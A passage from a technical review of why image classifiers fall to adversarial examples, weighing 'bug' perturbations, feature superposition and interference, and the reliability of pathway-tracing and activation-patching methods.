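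They tested this at ε = 16/255, with ordinary attacks and with Nakkiran's. After the random changes, the attacked network still gave the target label to 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial images but to only 3.9% of the non-transferring ones. It classified 85.7% of the non-transferring images correctly again. Most of these bugs therefore depend on an exact arrangement of pixel values that a small shift or rotation destroys.

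The gap is large, but the non-transferring examples came from an attack built to produce them. Crawford and colleagues ran neither this test nor the relabelling test on the low-scoring examples that ordinary attacks produce at 1/255. Those examples plausibly behave the same way, but the only evidence for this is their score.

### Sharp minima

A perturbation that fails after a slight rotation should also fail after a little random noise. To check this, Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss for the target label as they moved each of several images in two random directions. The loss formed a narrow pit, called a sharp minimum, around a low-scoring example. It formed a broad basin around a high-scoring one, like the basin around an ordinary image.

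These plots are illustrative, but a separate study of transfer is consistent with them. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) reports that adversarial examples transferred more successfully when the loss around them on a ResNet-50 varied less (correlation −0.92).

Sharpness might only reflect how far an attack has gone past the decision boundary. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, followed a ten-step attack at 8/255 and measured sharpness with respect to the last layer's weights. It peaked at the boundary, then fell almost to zero as the network became confident in the wrong class. Their measure contains the factor $\sum_j \hat y_j(1-\hat y_j)$, where $\hat y_j$ is the probability of class $j$. This factor is 0.5 when two classes tie and about 0.02 when one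 of them has 99%. Weak attacks often stop just past the boundary, where this measure is high regardless of what the attack added to the image. Crawford and colleagues varied pixels, not weights, so this finding doesn't refute theirs, but a fair comparison would match examples by the network's confidence.

*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) disproved a robustness guarantee that Walter and colleagues derived from their measure. The peak and fall don't depend on that guarantee.

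Crawford and colleagues picture bugs as irregular blind spots in the boundary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) give this partial support in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. On CIFAR-10, the boundary between an image and its nearest adversarial examples was more curved than the boundary between two real images, and adversarial training flattened both. But they also searched for the boundary in 50 perpendicular directions around each image, and its distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. This looks more like a boundary running close to the image over a wide region than like scattered pockets. They did not separate bugs from other adversarial examples, so the boundary could be shaped differently around each kind.

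### Training for flatness

Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also give a low loss:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert v\rVert \le r} L(w+v;\, x, y)\Big]$$

It perturbs the weights $w$ by some $v$ of length at most $r$, whereas adversarial training perturbs the images. The two methods are related because a layer multiplies its weights by its inputs, so changing either changes the layer's output.

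Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, found that sharpness-aware minimization raised accuracy under a weak attack from 3.4% to 25.4%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 76.0% to 78.7%. They argue that it makes a network rely more on robust features. In their simple model, with one robust feature and many fragile ones, both methods increase the relative weight on the robust feature, but the increase from sharpness-aware minimization is only about $\tfrac{2}{3}r^2$, or less than 1% for $r = 0.1$.

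Crawford and colleagues offer another explanation, that sharpness-aware training removes bugs but leaves the features as fragile as before. After this training, the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.05 fell from 51.4% to 9.2% at 1/255, and from 32.3% to 8.0% at 3/255. To estimate how large a perturbation must be to change the features themselves, they followed the ensemble's gradients instead of the attacked network's and recorded the smallest perturbation that changed the attacked network's answer. It averaged about 3.3/255 for both ordinary and sharpness-aware training, but 13/255 for adversarial training.

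This comparison is the strongest evidence that there are two separate weaknesses, because one training method reduces the first and leaves the second unchanged. It is also consistent with the results at different values of ε. If changing the features takes a perturbation of 3.3/255 on average, an attack limited to 1/255 will usually have to succeed without changing them.

### Two kinds of route in one sample

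Neither Nakkiran nor Crawford and colleagues traced routes, so what their results imply about routes is an inference. A study that pools all successful attacks may mix bugs with examples that use features, in proportions that depend largely on ε. Suppose, with invented figures, that the routes of feature-based examples overlap with the target class's route by 0.9 and those of bugs by 0.5. Using the shares below 0.05 for the ordinary ResNet-50 as the shares of bugs, the average overlap would be about 0.69 at 1/255 and 0.90 at 8/255. Two groups using the same tracing method and network could then report different degrees of sharing because they chose different values of ε.

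The share of adversarial examples that are bugs could also depend on the type of attack. Crawford and colleagues tested only projected gradient descent, which uses most of the perturbation size it is allowed. Attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation may produce more bugs, and tracing studies such as Qiu and colleagues' combined attacks of very different designs. Most of those studies also used ImageNet or handwritten digits, for which nobody has measured the share of bugs.

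Nakkiran's attack allows a controlled comparison. Researchers could alter the same image twice, at the same ε and towards the same target class, once with the ordinary loss and once with Nakkiran's, and trace both versions through the attacked network. If the channels shared with real target-class images detect features that the perturbation adds, the ordinary version should activate those channels through connections more like those of real images than the other version does. If both versions follow the same route, sharing that route with real images is little evidence that the perturbation contains genuine features.

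## The case that the routes are interference between packed features

Superposition could make a network easy to fool even if every feature it has learned is sound. Because the packed features overlap, an attacker could increase a monkey feature's activation by changing many things in the picture that have nothing to do with monkeys. Elhage, Hume and colleagues raised this possibility in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022). Later studies support it well in small artificial networks but much less in image classifiers.

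### Three features in two dimensions

In a layer with only two channels, the activations are a point in a plane. An internal feature is a direction in that plane, and the network reads the feature's strength from how far the point lies along that direction. If two features have perpendicular directions, changing one doesn't affect the reading of the other. A third direction can't be perpendicular to both, and the most even arrangement places the three 120° apart.

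If the features are fur, feathers and wheels, each with a direction of length 1, the overlap between any two directions is their inner product, the cosine of 120°, or −0.5. A picture with only fur, at strength 1, gives a reading of 1 for fur and −0.5 for both feathers and wheels. Setting negative readings to zero removes the two false ones, so the layer represents three features in two dimensions without error. But a picture of a dog in a car contains both fur and wheels, and each reading drops to 0.5 because each feature subtracts half its strength from the other. Superposition therefore works best for sparse features, which are absent from most images and so rarely appear together.

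For any number of features, the reading of feature $j$ is

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

where $h$ holds the layer's activations, $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction. The first term is the feature's own strength. The sum is the interference, in which each other feature counts in proportion to its overlap with feature $j$. An ordinary image activates few features, so few terms in the sum matter. As Stevinson and colleagues point out, an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural images never produce.

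### How small pushes add up

Suppose one feature overlaps with each of 99 others by 0.1 or −0.1. An ordinary image that activates three of the others at strength 1 causes a false reading of at most 0.3 for the first feature. The layer can remove this reading by subtracting 0.3 and then setting negative values to zero.

An attacker who can move every feature by up to 0.1 will raise those with a positive overlap and lower those with a negative one. That adds 99 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 to the reading, and moving the feature itself adds 0.1, for a total of 1.09. After the layer subtracts 0.3, the reading is 0.79, as if the feature were strongly present. Without the overlaps, the attacker could raise the reading by only 0.1.

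The advantage is smaller if the limit applies to the perturbation's total length. With a total length of 1, an attacker could raise the feature itself by 1, and making the best use of the overlaps would increase the reading to only 1.41.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that an attacker can exploit overlaps at every layer, because false activations in one layer become inputs to the next. They think perturbations look like noise because the features an attack changes may have nothing in common except their overlap with the target feature.

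### The best attack on a small network

Stevinson and colleagues worked out which perturbation exploits the overlaps best in a simple network. Its input $x$ holds several numbers for each of $K$ classes, which serve as evidence for that class, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. The network compresses the input into $m$ numbers and computes the class scores from them:

$$h = W_e\,x, \qquad z = W_d\,h$$

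When $m$ is smaller than $K$, the class directions have to overlap. Because the rule for the correct answer is known, the researchers could recompute that answer after every perturbation. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one. Nobody can check this as exactly with photographs.

Their Proposition 1 gives the perturbation of a fixed length that most increases the score of class $k$ relative to class $j$:

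$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

Here $w_k$ and $w_j$ are the rows of $W_d$ that compute the two scores. The proof is short. The lead of class $k$ over class $j$ is $z_k - z_j = (w_k - w_j)^\top h$. Adding $\delta$ to the input adds $W_e\,\delta$ to $h$, so the lead grows by

$$(w_k - w_j)^\top W_e\,\delta = \delta^\top \left[\, W_e^\top (w_k - w_j) \,\right]$$

This is the inner product of $\delta$ with a fixed vector. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for a given length of $\delta$, it is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as that vector.

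The best change to each input number $i$ is therefore proportional to $v_i^\top (w_k - w_j)$, where $v_i$ is the direction in which that number moves $h$. In the trained networks, the evidence for a class moved $h$ in nearly the same direction that the network used to read that class. So the overlaps between class directions determine how much an attack changes the evidence for each class, including classes other than its source and target.

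### Two arrangements of three classes

Two small models from the same paper show how much an attack's effect depends on the arrangement of the class directions. Both fit three classes into a plane and differ only in the direction of class 3. For an attack from class 1 to class 2, the inner product of $v_2 - v_1 = (-1, 1)$ with each class direction gives the change in that class's evidence.

| | Model A | Model B |
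|---|---|---|
| Direction of class 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of class 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Direction of class 3 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Relative change to class 1 evidence | −1 | −1 |
| Relative change to class 2 evidence | +1 | +1 |
| Relative change to class 3 evidence | 0 | −1.41 |

In Model A, class 3 overlaps equally with classes 1 and 2, so changing the evidence for class 3 would shift both their scores by the same amount, and the attack doesn't change it. In Model B, class 3 overlaps positively with class 1 and negatively with class 2, and the attack changes the evidence for class 3 more than the evidence for class 1 or class 2.

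The reverse attack in Model B, from class 2 to class 1, adds evidence for class 3. Suppose an input has evidence of 0.3, 0.5 and 0 for the three classes, so class 2 is correct. The network's scores are 0.3, 0.5 and −0.14, and it classifies the input correctly. A perturbation of length 0.12 changes the evidence to 0.36, 0.44 and 0.085. Class 2 still has the most evidence, but the small amount of evidence for class 3, an unrelated class, raises the score for class 1 above the score for class 2. The scores are now about 0.42, 0.38 and 0.03, so the network classifies the input as class 1.

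This can't happen between classes 1 and 2 in Model A, because the difference between their scores always equals the difference between their evidence. An attack can't reverse the order of the scores without also reversing the correct order. The two models pack the same number of classes into the same plane, so the amount of packing alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a network is.

### Attacks with and without overlap

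To test the formula, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks that squeezed 6, 30 or 90 classes into 2, 10 or 30 dimensions. They attacked these networks with projected gradient descent and compared each successful perturbation with the predicted one. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.97 for the smallest network, 0.96 for the middle one and 0.92 for the largest. For random directions it averaged 0. Attacks that didn't use exact gradients matched the prediction less closely. On the largest network, an attack that estimates gradients from repeated trials reached 0.79, and an attack that searches without gradients reached 0.55.

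This agreement is weaker evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability than it may seem. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the attack formula doesn't by itself establish superposition as the source. The formula holds for any network of this linear form, whether or not its directions overlap, and an attack that follows gradients ought to find the steepest direction. In an independent 2026 replication of the toy experiments, attacks matched the formula almost perfectly in networks with superposition. They also matched it in networks without superposition, although there they failed to change the network's answer.

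The experiments that remove superposition are more informative. When the compressed layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network gave each class a perpendicular direction, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any ε tested. The researchers also added classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed. The table shows the accuracy under attack in their experiment and in the replication.

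| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

Accuracy falls steadily in every column, though the individual figures differ, partly because the replication trained its networks for longer and used a stronger attack. The original figures of 98.7% and 92.0% seem to conflict with the finding that no attack succeeded without superposition, but the errors may include mistakes that the networks made without any attack, which this measure also counts.

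Adding classes also makes the task harder, since a network with eight classes has seven possible wrong answers and one with two classes has only one. Stevinson and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by forcing one class direction to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's evidence unchanged, as the formula predicts. In these networks, attacks use the overlaps between directions and don't affect directions that don't overlap.

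### Image classifiers with a narrow last stage

Stevinson and colleagues then studied vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and process the patches together. They inserted a bottleneck, a layer with few dimensions, just before the class scores. The bottleneck had 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation raised or lowered each class's score and how much each class's direction overlapped with $w_t - w_s$, the difference between the target and source directions. They then correlated the two measurements across classes, leaving out the source and target classes, which would match by construction. In one attack that made a network label a truck "car", the perturbation also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted.

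| CIFAR-10 vision transformers | 2 dimensions | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two lists | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Average size of overlap between class directions | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under attack at ε = 2/255 | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

The correlation also fell on CIFAR-100, from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Networks without an inserted bottleneck could show the same pattern. When training penalized large weights more strongly, such a network effectively used 6 dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

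These correlations describe what happens to other classes, such as the horse and the ship, whose scores needn't change for an attack to switch the classification from truck to car. With only two dimensions, any shift that moves the activations from "truck" towards "car" will also move the other scores in much the pattern set by the overlaps. The figure of 0.89 is good evidence that interference shapes the side effects of an attack, but weaker evidence that interference makes the attack succeed.

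The last row of the table is the main problem for this account. Stevinson and colleagues include these figures to show that narrow bottlenecks don't simply weaken a network in general. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images rises from 50.2% to 77.2% as the bottleneck widens, while accuracy under attack hardly changes. But the same figures are evidence against interference in the final layer being the main cause of the vulnerability. Between 2 and 10 dimensions, the average overlap drops by four-fifths, almost to 1/9, the value for ten evenly spread directions. Attacks still defeat about 85% of the images that the widest network had classified correctly, compared with 80% for the narrowest.

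Most of the vulnerability in these networks must therefore come from something other than overlapping class directions in the last layer. The source could be interference in earlier layers, where the features have no known labels and Stevinson and colleagues have only exploratory results. It could equally be fragile features or faults in the decision boundary. Stevinson and colleagues don't claim that superposition is necessary for vulnerability. They expect attacks to exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation, which may be superposition in a network that is short of capacity and something else in another network.

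### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis make a bolder claim, that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then try to reconstruct them:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

where ReLU is the rule that sets negative values to zero. These networks have no classes to confuse. An attack succeeds to the extent that it increases the reconstruction error, and its length is limited to 10% of the average input's.

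They intervened in both directions. First, they changed the amount of superposition by varying how often each feature was present, from 100% of the time down to 10%. The rarer the features, the more of them the network packed into each dimension and the more vulnerable it became, except that vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, where the interference is negative and the ReLU can remove it. Elhage and colleagues had already found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

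Second, they changed robustness through adversarial training and then measured superposition. The adversarially trained networks packed fewer features into each dimension than the ordinary networks did, and their average interference between features was about half as large.

The first intervention, making features rarer, is more relevant to what causes adversarial examples, but it also changes the inputs on which the researchers measure robustness. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, because fewer active features give an attacker fewer openings. However, a network with more superposition has also learned more features, and an attacker may benefit from their number as well as their overlap.

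Nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether changing robustness changes superposition. They used ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with perturbations of different sizes. They trained sparse autoencoders on each network's layers to reconstruct the activations from only 8, 16 or 32 features at a time. The autoencoders made smaller errors on more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since activations are easier to reconstruct when they contain fewer features with less overlap.

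The error measures superposition only indirectly, so it could fall for other reasons. For instance, an adversarially trained network that ignores fine detail may have activations that vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to rewrite even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before. Gorton and Lewis say they know of no such alternative explanation, but they accept that their indirect measures may not capture superposition fully. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also notes that the measure's confounds are untested.

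In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated 126 autoencoder features on average, and images altered by projected gradient descent activated 351. An attack that works by slightly changing many overlapping features should have this effect. But an autoencoder may also need extra features to represent any unfamiliar set of activations. Images from a one-step attack also showed almost no increase, activating only 128 features.

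### Does adversarial training always reduce superposition?

Even if adversarial training reduces superposition, interference may not be why ordinary networks are vulnerable. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network abandon its non-robust features. The network then has fewer features to pack, so superposition falls as a side effect. If so, Ilyas and colleagues would also have predicted Gorton and Lewis's results.

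Elimadi tested the idea in the same kind of toy network, with 30 robust features scaled up sixfold and 70 non-robust features scaled down to a fifth of their size. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. The ordinary network kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

But the set-up makes this outcome hard to avoid. The attacks were 10% as long as the average input, and the large features account for nearly all of that input's length. The permitted perturbation was therefore about five times as large as a non-robust feature could be. The network could not have reconstructed such a feature reliably under attack, and it lost little accuracy by dropping it. The experiment shows that Elimadi's explanation is possible, but not that real networks work this way.

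There is also evidence that adversarial training can have the opposite effect. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count a layer's "effective features" from the activations of a sparse autoencoder. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation, the count is

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Four features with equal shares of the activation count as 4. If one accounts for 97% and the others for 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons in the layer gives the paper's measure of superposition.

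Bereska and colleagues reasoned that if superposition caused the vulnerability, adversarial training should always lower the number of effective features. On tasks with two classes, the number instead rose to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose by up to four times in the deep ones. The rise disappeared in a version of the network a quarter as wide. They conclude that networks with spare capacity gain robustness by adding features, while networks without it have to drop some.

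The results of Bereska and colleagues and those of Gorton and Lewis for ResNet-18 support different conclusions, although the two groups used different images and measures. Neither group measured the overlaps that an attack would exploit. Bereska and colleagues warn that their count depends on the quality of the autoencoder and is best used for comparisons.

A defender of the interference account could reply that the arrangement of features matters more than their number. Models A and B differ in this way, and Gorton and Lewis noticed that networks with equal superposition weren't equally robust. An adversarially trained network might store more features but arrange them so their overlaps do less harm. This is plausible, but it means we can't confirm or refute the account by counting features.

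### A real feature reached by an accidental path

If interference is responsible, a route may end at a genuine feature but activate it through unrelated ones. For example, a monkey-face detector can be good at recognising monkeys in any collection of photographs, but an attack could still activate it through traces of wheels, feathers and dozens of other things whose directions overlap with it.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe such paths in terms of connections between features. When two neighbouring layers both pack their features, the connections between those features overlap too. The strength of each connection then combines what the task requires with a by-product of the packing, which they call an interference weight. Activity does flow along interference weights, but they don't help the network with its task. Olah and colleagues mention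 the hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples. One way to identify them is to remove one connection at a time and measure the loss on ordinary data, which increases if the connection was useful and stays the same or decreases if it was an interference weight.

Size alone doesn't separate interference weights from useful ones. Anthropic, the company behind the note, had earlier studied a small language model in which some interference weights were as large as useful ones. The note is informal, and readers are asked to treat all its claims with low confidence.

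An interference weight belongs in a traced route because the connection helped produce the answer, but its presence there doesn't show that the feature at the start of the connection has anything to do with the class at the end.

Interference between packed features would explain fairly well why altered images activate the same high-layer channels as the target class, but often through different connections. The other accounts are also consistent with this pattern, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues measured how much the features in their routes overlapped.

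### Overlaps that follow the data

Such a path may not be an accident, because the meaning of features can affect how a network arranges them. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Words that often occur together ended up with overlapping directions. For example, "December" overlapped with "Christmas", so the presence of one helped the network reconstruct the other.

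Two features that always appear together at equal strength show how this kind of interference can help. A network with a single dimension can give both features the same direction, and store each at a weight of 0.71. The reading of either feature is then half its own strength plus half the other's:

$$\hat f_1 = \tfrac{1}{2} f_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} f_2$$

When the two features are equal, the reading of the first is exact, though half of it comes from interference. If an attacker raises only the second feature by 1, that reading rises by 0.5.

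Networks seem to place correlated features close together mainly when space is short. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks tended to give correlated features perpendicular directions when there was enough room, placed them close together when there was less, and merged them when there was less still. Prieto and colleagues found that clusters of related words were clearest when the compression was tight or when training penalised large weights. Image classifiers may also place related classes close together, since Stevinson and colleagues observed that "cat" lay closer to "dog" than to less similar classes.

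These overlaps reflect correlations in the training data, which may not hold elsewhere. Prieto and colleagues note that interference helps less on new data with different correlations. If nearly every cow in a dataset stands on grass, a network with too few dimensions to keep its features separate may represent cows and grass in overlapping directions. The cow feature will then activate too weakly for a cow on a beach, and an attacker can strengthen it in any picture by pushing the internal feature for grass. That attack would exploit both interference and a shortcut.

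## Whether an extracted route is what the network actually used

All four accounts offer explanations for why an altered panda and real monkeys share part of a route. But the tracing methods would produce some of that overlap whatever the perturbation contained.

### Agreement that the methods build in

The effective-path method of Qiu and colleagues starts at the neuron for the predicted class and works backwards. If the network labels two images "monkey", both paths start at the same neuron and draw on the same incoming weights. Activations can't be negative after a ReLU, so only connections with positive weights can raise the score and enter the path.

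Suppose the last layer has 100 channels, 40 of them have positive weights for "monkey", and each route keeps 10. If the network labelled two images "monkey" and each route's channels were drawn at random from those 40, the routes would share 2.5 channels on average. If it labelled one image "monkey" and the other "truck", and the two classes had unrelated weights, the average would be 1. Sharing a label therefore makes the overlap two and a half times as large, even if the images have nothing else in common.

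The gates have a similar bias, because Wang and colleagues' search preserves the network's prediction even when it is wrong. Channels that support "car wheel" therefore tend to stay open for both a real wheel and an altered image of a cat, especially near the output, where channels affect the class scores most directly. When the researchers clustered unaltered images by their gates, the clusters matched the classes better in higher layers. So we should expect any image that the network labels "car wheel" to have increasingly wheel-like gates towards the output, and the attack on the tabby cat image showed little more than that.

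Lyu and colleagues trace forwards from the pixels, which should avoid the problem. But in each layer they restrict the pathways to channels that are important for the classification, so the extracted route still depends partly on the prediction.

Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the channels before they look at any altered image. Xu and colleagues did this by using marked photographs to find channels for lamps and sofas. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) ranks neurons by their importance for each class, then measures how attacks change the activations of neurons important for the true class, the wrong class and other classes. It also includes failed attacks, which lowered activations in all these groups.

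### Which findings survive

Qiu and colleagues traced each image's route back from its predicted class and compared it with that class's route, which inflates the overlap for both ordinary and altered images. This bias can't explain why altered images still overlapped less than ordinary ones. The bias is strongest in the last layers, yet on AlexNet the last three layers were enough to detect every kind of attack about as well as the whole network, except for randomly generated images, which required a fourth layer.

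*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) compared images of real zebras with adversarial images, all of which the network labelled "zebra". It measured how strongly the "zebra" score responded to various visual concepts. The distribution of these measurements differed between the two groups.

These differences are real but may not be specific to attacks. Any disturbance might move an image off the usual route, so one necessary control is a photograph with random noise of the same size as the perturbation. Lyu and colleagues ran a similar test with cropped and rotated images and found a contrast in distance comparable to that of adversarial images. Some of the extra distance between an altered deer image and a real airplane image therefore probably comes from disturbance in general.

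Qiu and colleagues found that their detector also caught images of pure noise on AlexNet, with an AUC of 0.91. In a two-dimensional map of the overlaps, the noise images clustered separately from the adversarial images. This suggests that the two kinds of image leave the usual route in different ways, but pure noise is a poor substitute for a slightly noisy photograph.

A second control is natural errors, such as unaltered panda images that the network mistakes for monkeys. Like the altered images, they show pandas that the network labels "monkey", but they contain no perturbation. If both groups deviate from the monkey route in the same way, the deviation comes from the image being a misclassified panda. If the altered images come closer to the route of real monkeys than natural errors do, the perturbation has probably added something. Neither Wang's group nor Qiu's reports this comparison.

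The real images should also match the adversarial ones in confidence, because the gates have to reproduce the full list of class probabilities. If an altered panda scores 0.46 for "beagle", the other classes total 0.54, and the channels that support them must stay open too. For a real beagle that scores 0.95, the other classes total only 0.05. The two routes would differ even if both images contained the same evidence for a beagle.

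Finally, a difference between the routes extracted for two images means little unless it is larger than the difference between two equally good routes for one image. Cao and colleagues found two such routes for a single image of a deer. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that in vision transformers, too, several partly overlapping sets of connections can produce similar behaviour. It suggests treating the result of a search as a distribution over plausible circuits.

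### Routes through silent neurons

A route can also contain neurons that did not contribute to the original answer. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) examines the principle behind both the gates and the datapaths, which is to find a small group of neurons that preserves the network's output. The paper calls a neuron dead on an image if its activation there is zero. Such a neuron contributes nothing, because zero times any weight is zero.

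Pruning can activate a neuron that was inactive in the full network. Suppose the neuron receives 2 from one neighbour and −3 from another. The sum is −1, so the non-linear rule sets its activation to zero. If the search removes the second neighbour, the sum becomes 2 and the neuron becomes active. It can then help the pruned network keep the original label, although it contributed nothing in the full network.

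Khakzar and colleagues designed a deliberately bad search that repeatedly removes the least relevant neurons but never the dead ones. When they ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and kept 10% of the neurons, about 69% of the neurons in the resulting routes had been dead on the original image. So a route can preserve the network's answer and still consist mostly of neurons that the network didn't use.

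The gates did much better. When they all started at 1, as in the original method, about 8% of the selected neurons had been dead. Routes drifted further from the active neurons when the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, probably because random gates distort the network's real activations from the start, while gates set to 1 leave them unchanged.

Khakzar and colleagues also restricted the network to a given route and generated the images that produced the strongest response. With most pruning methods these images looked like noise, but with gates that started at 1 they did not. For a picture of a bird, the top neuron in the gate route responded to feathers. The original gate routes therefore seem mostly sound for ordinary images.

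Nobody has measured the share of dead neurons for adversarial images. It could matter more for these images, because a search that must preserve the label "monkey" would tend to activate neurons that support that label. This would increase the apparent sharing with images of real monkeys.

As an alternative, Khakzar and colleagues select neurons by their contribution to the output $z$. For a neuron with activation $a_j$, they estimate this in two ways:

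$$c_j = \left| a_j \frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} \right| \qquad \text{or} \qquad c_j = a_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z(\alpha a_j)}{\partial a_j}\, d\alpha$$

The first approximates how much the output would change if the neuron's activation were zero. The second adds up the neuron's effect as its activation rises from zero to its actual value. Both give a dead neuron a contribution of zero, so it can't be part of the route.

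To check whether these routes reflect what matters in an image, Khakzar and colleagues used them to rank pixels, removed the top-ranked pixels and retrained the network. On CIFAR-10, the area under the resulting accuracy curve was 0.58 and 0.57 for the two measures, compared with 0.72 and 0.74 when they applied the same measures directly to pixels. Using the routes therefore picked out pixels that the network needed more.

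Effective paths also exclude dead neurons, since a connection from a dead neuron has a product of zero. But both methods still start from a chosen output, so selecting neurons by contribution doesn't remove the built-in agreement between images with the same label.

### Predicting an attack and causing an error

A detector can detect attacks using any difference that accompanies them, even if that difference doesn't help produce the wrong answer. This limits what we can learn from *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which follows adversarial images through the sparse features of a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images in text.

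One detector of attacked images uses sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features, trained on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. It flags any image that activates too many of the 256 features whose activity rose most, on average, between clean and attacked images. When the features came from one dataset and the test images from another, a version that combined three layers caught 96.2% of attacks on average, and 93.1% of the images it flagged were attacked.

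Many of the same features were selected for everyday photographs and medical images. Such features are more likely to respond to the perturbation's texture than to any object the attack was meant to suggest. The overlap between different attacks was also largest in the first block of the vision encoder. Features selected there with an older attack detected 83% to 98% of images from two newer attacks, while features from the layer that passes visual information to the language model detected 28% to 58%. This resembles the pattern Zhang and colleagues saw across target classes in image classifiers.

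The researchers did not test whether suppressing these features would restore the correct description, or whether random noise would activate them too. The features predict attacks, but they may be a side effect of the attack rather than the cause of the wrong description.

*Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) masks the parts of an image that most influence the network's decision, and reports that this changes the network's answer on adversarial images but not on ordinary ones. Because the intervention is on the input, it doesn't identify the internal route that produces the error.

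### Swapping activations

Wang et al. and Qiu et al. both showed that accuracy falls when they switch off parts of their extracted routes, but they tested this on ordinary images. Switching off a channel can also put the network into a state that no image would produce. Copying activations between an image and its adversarial version is a better test of what causes the error.

Let $x$ be the original panda, $x'$ the altered one, and $g$ the lead of "monkey" over "panda" in the class scores. Researchers run the network on $x$, replace the activations on the route $R$ with those from $x'$, and let the later layers continue as usual. The share of the attack's effect that the route carries is

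$$\frac{g(x;\, R \leftarrow x') - g(x)}{g(x') - g(x)}$$

*A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) calls the copying step activation patching and uses a similar ratio of mediated to total effect to measure how much of the effect passes through a component.

Suppose the lead is −4 for the original image and 6 for the altered one. If copying the route into the clean run raises the lead to 2, the route carries 60% of the effect and is enough to change the label. The reverse swap copies the route's clean activations into the altered run. If this lowers the lead to −1, it removes 70% of the effect and the label returns to "panda", so the attack needed this route to succeed. The two shares can differ because channels interact.

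Copying every channel of a layer would necessarily reproduce the whole effect, at least in a network where no connection skips that layer. The result is therefore informative only if copying a small route reproduces much more of the effect than copying a random set of equally many channels. To test whether the altered panda shares a route with the target class, researchers should also select the route using only real monkey images, before they trace the panda. If copying those channels produces the error, the tracing method can't have created the agreement.

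The same approach could test whether the added eye activates the monkey-face channel. Cao and colleagues describe the eye's effect on that channel as a "domino effect", but they inferred this from the activations along the datapath. If they are right, restoring the clean activations at the small spot where the eye appeared should stop the monkey-face channel from activating.

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, did the first of the two swaps by copying channels of the first convolutional layer from the altered image into the clean run. They used only test images that the network had classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, they attacked a ResNet-20 with 16 channels in that layer, using Auto-PGD, a stronger version of projected gradient descent, at ε = 8/255.

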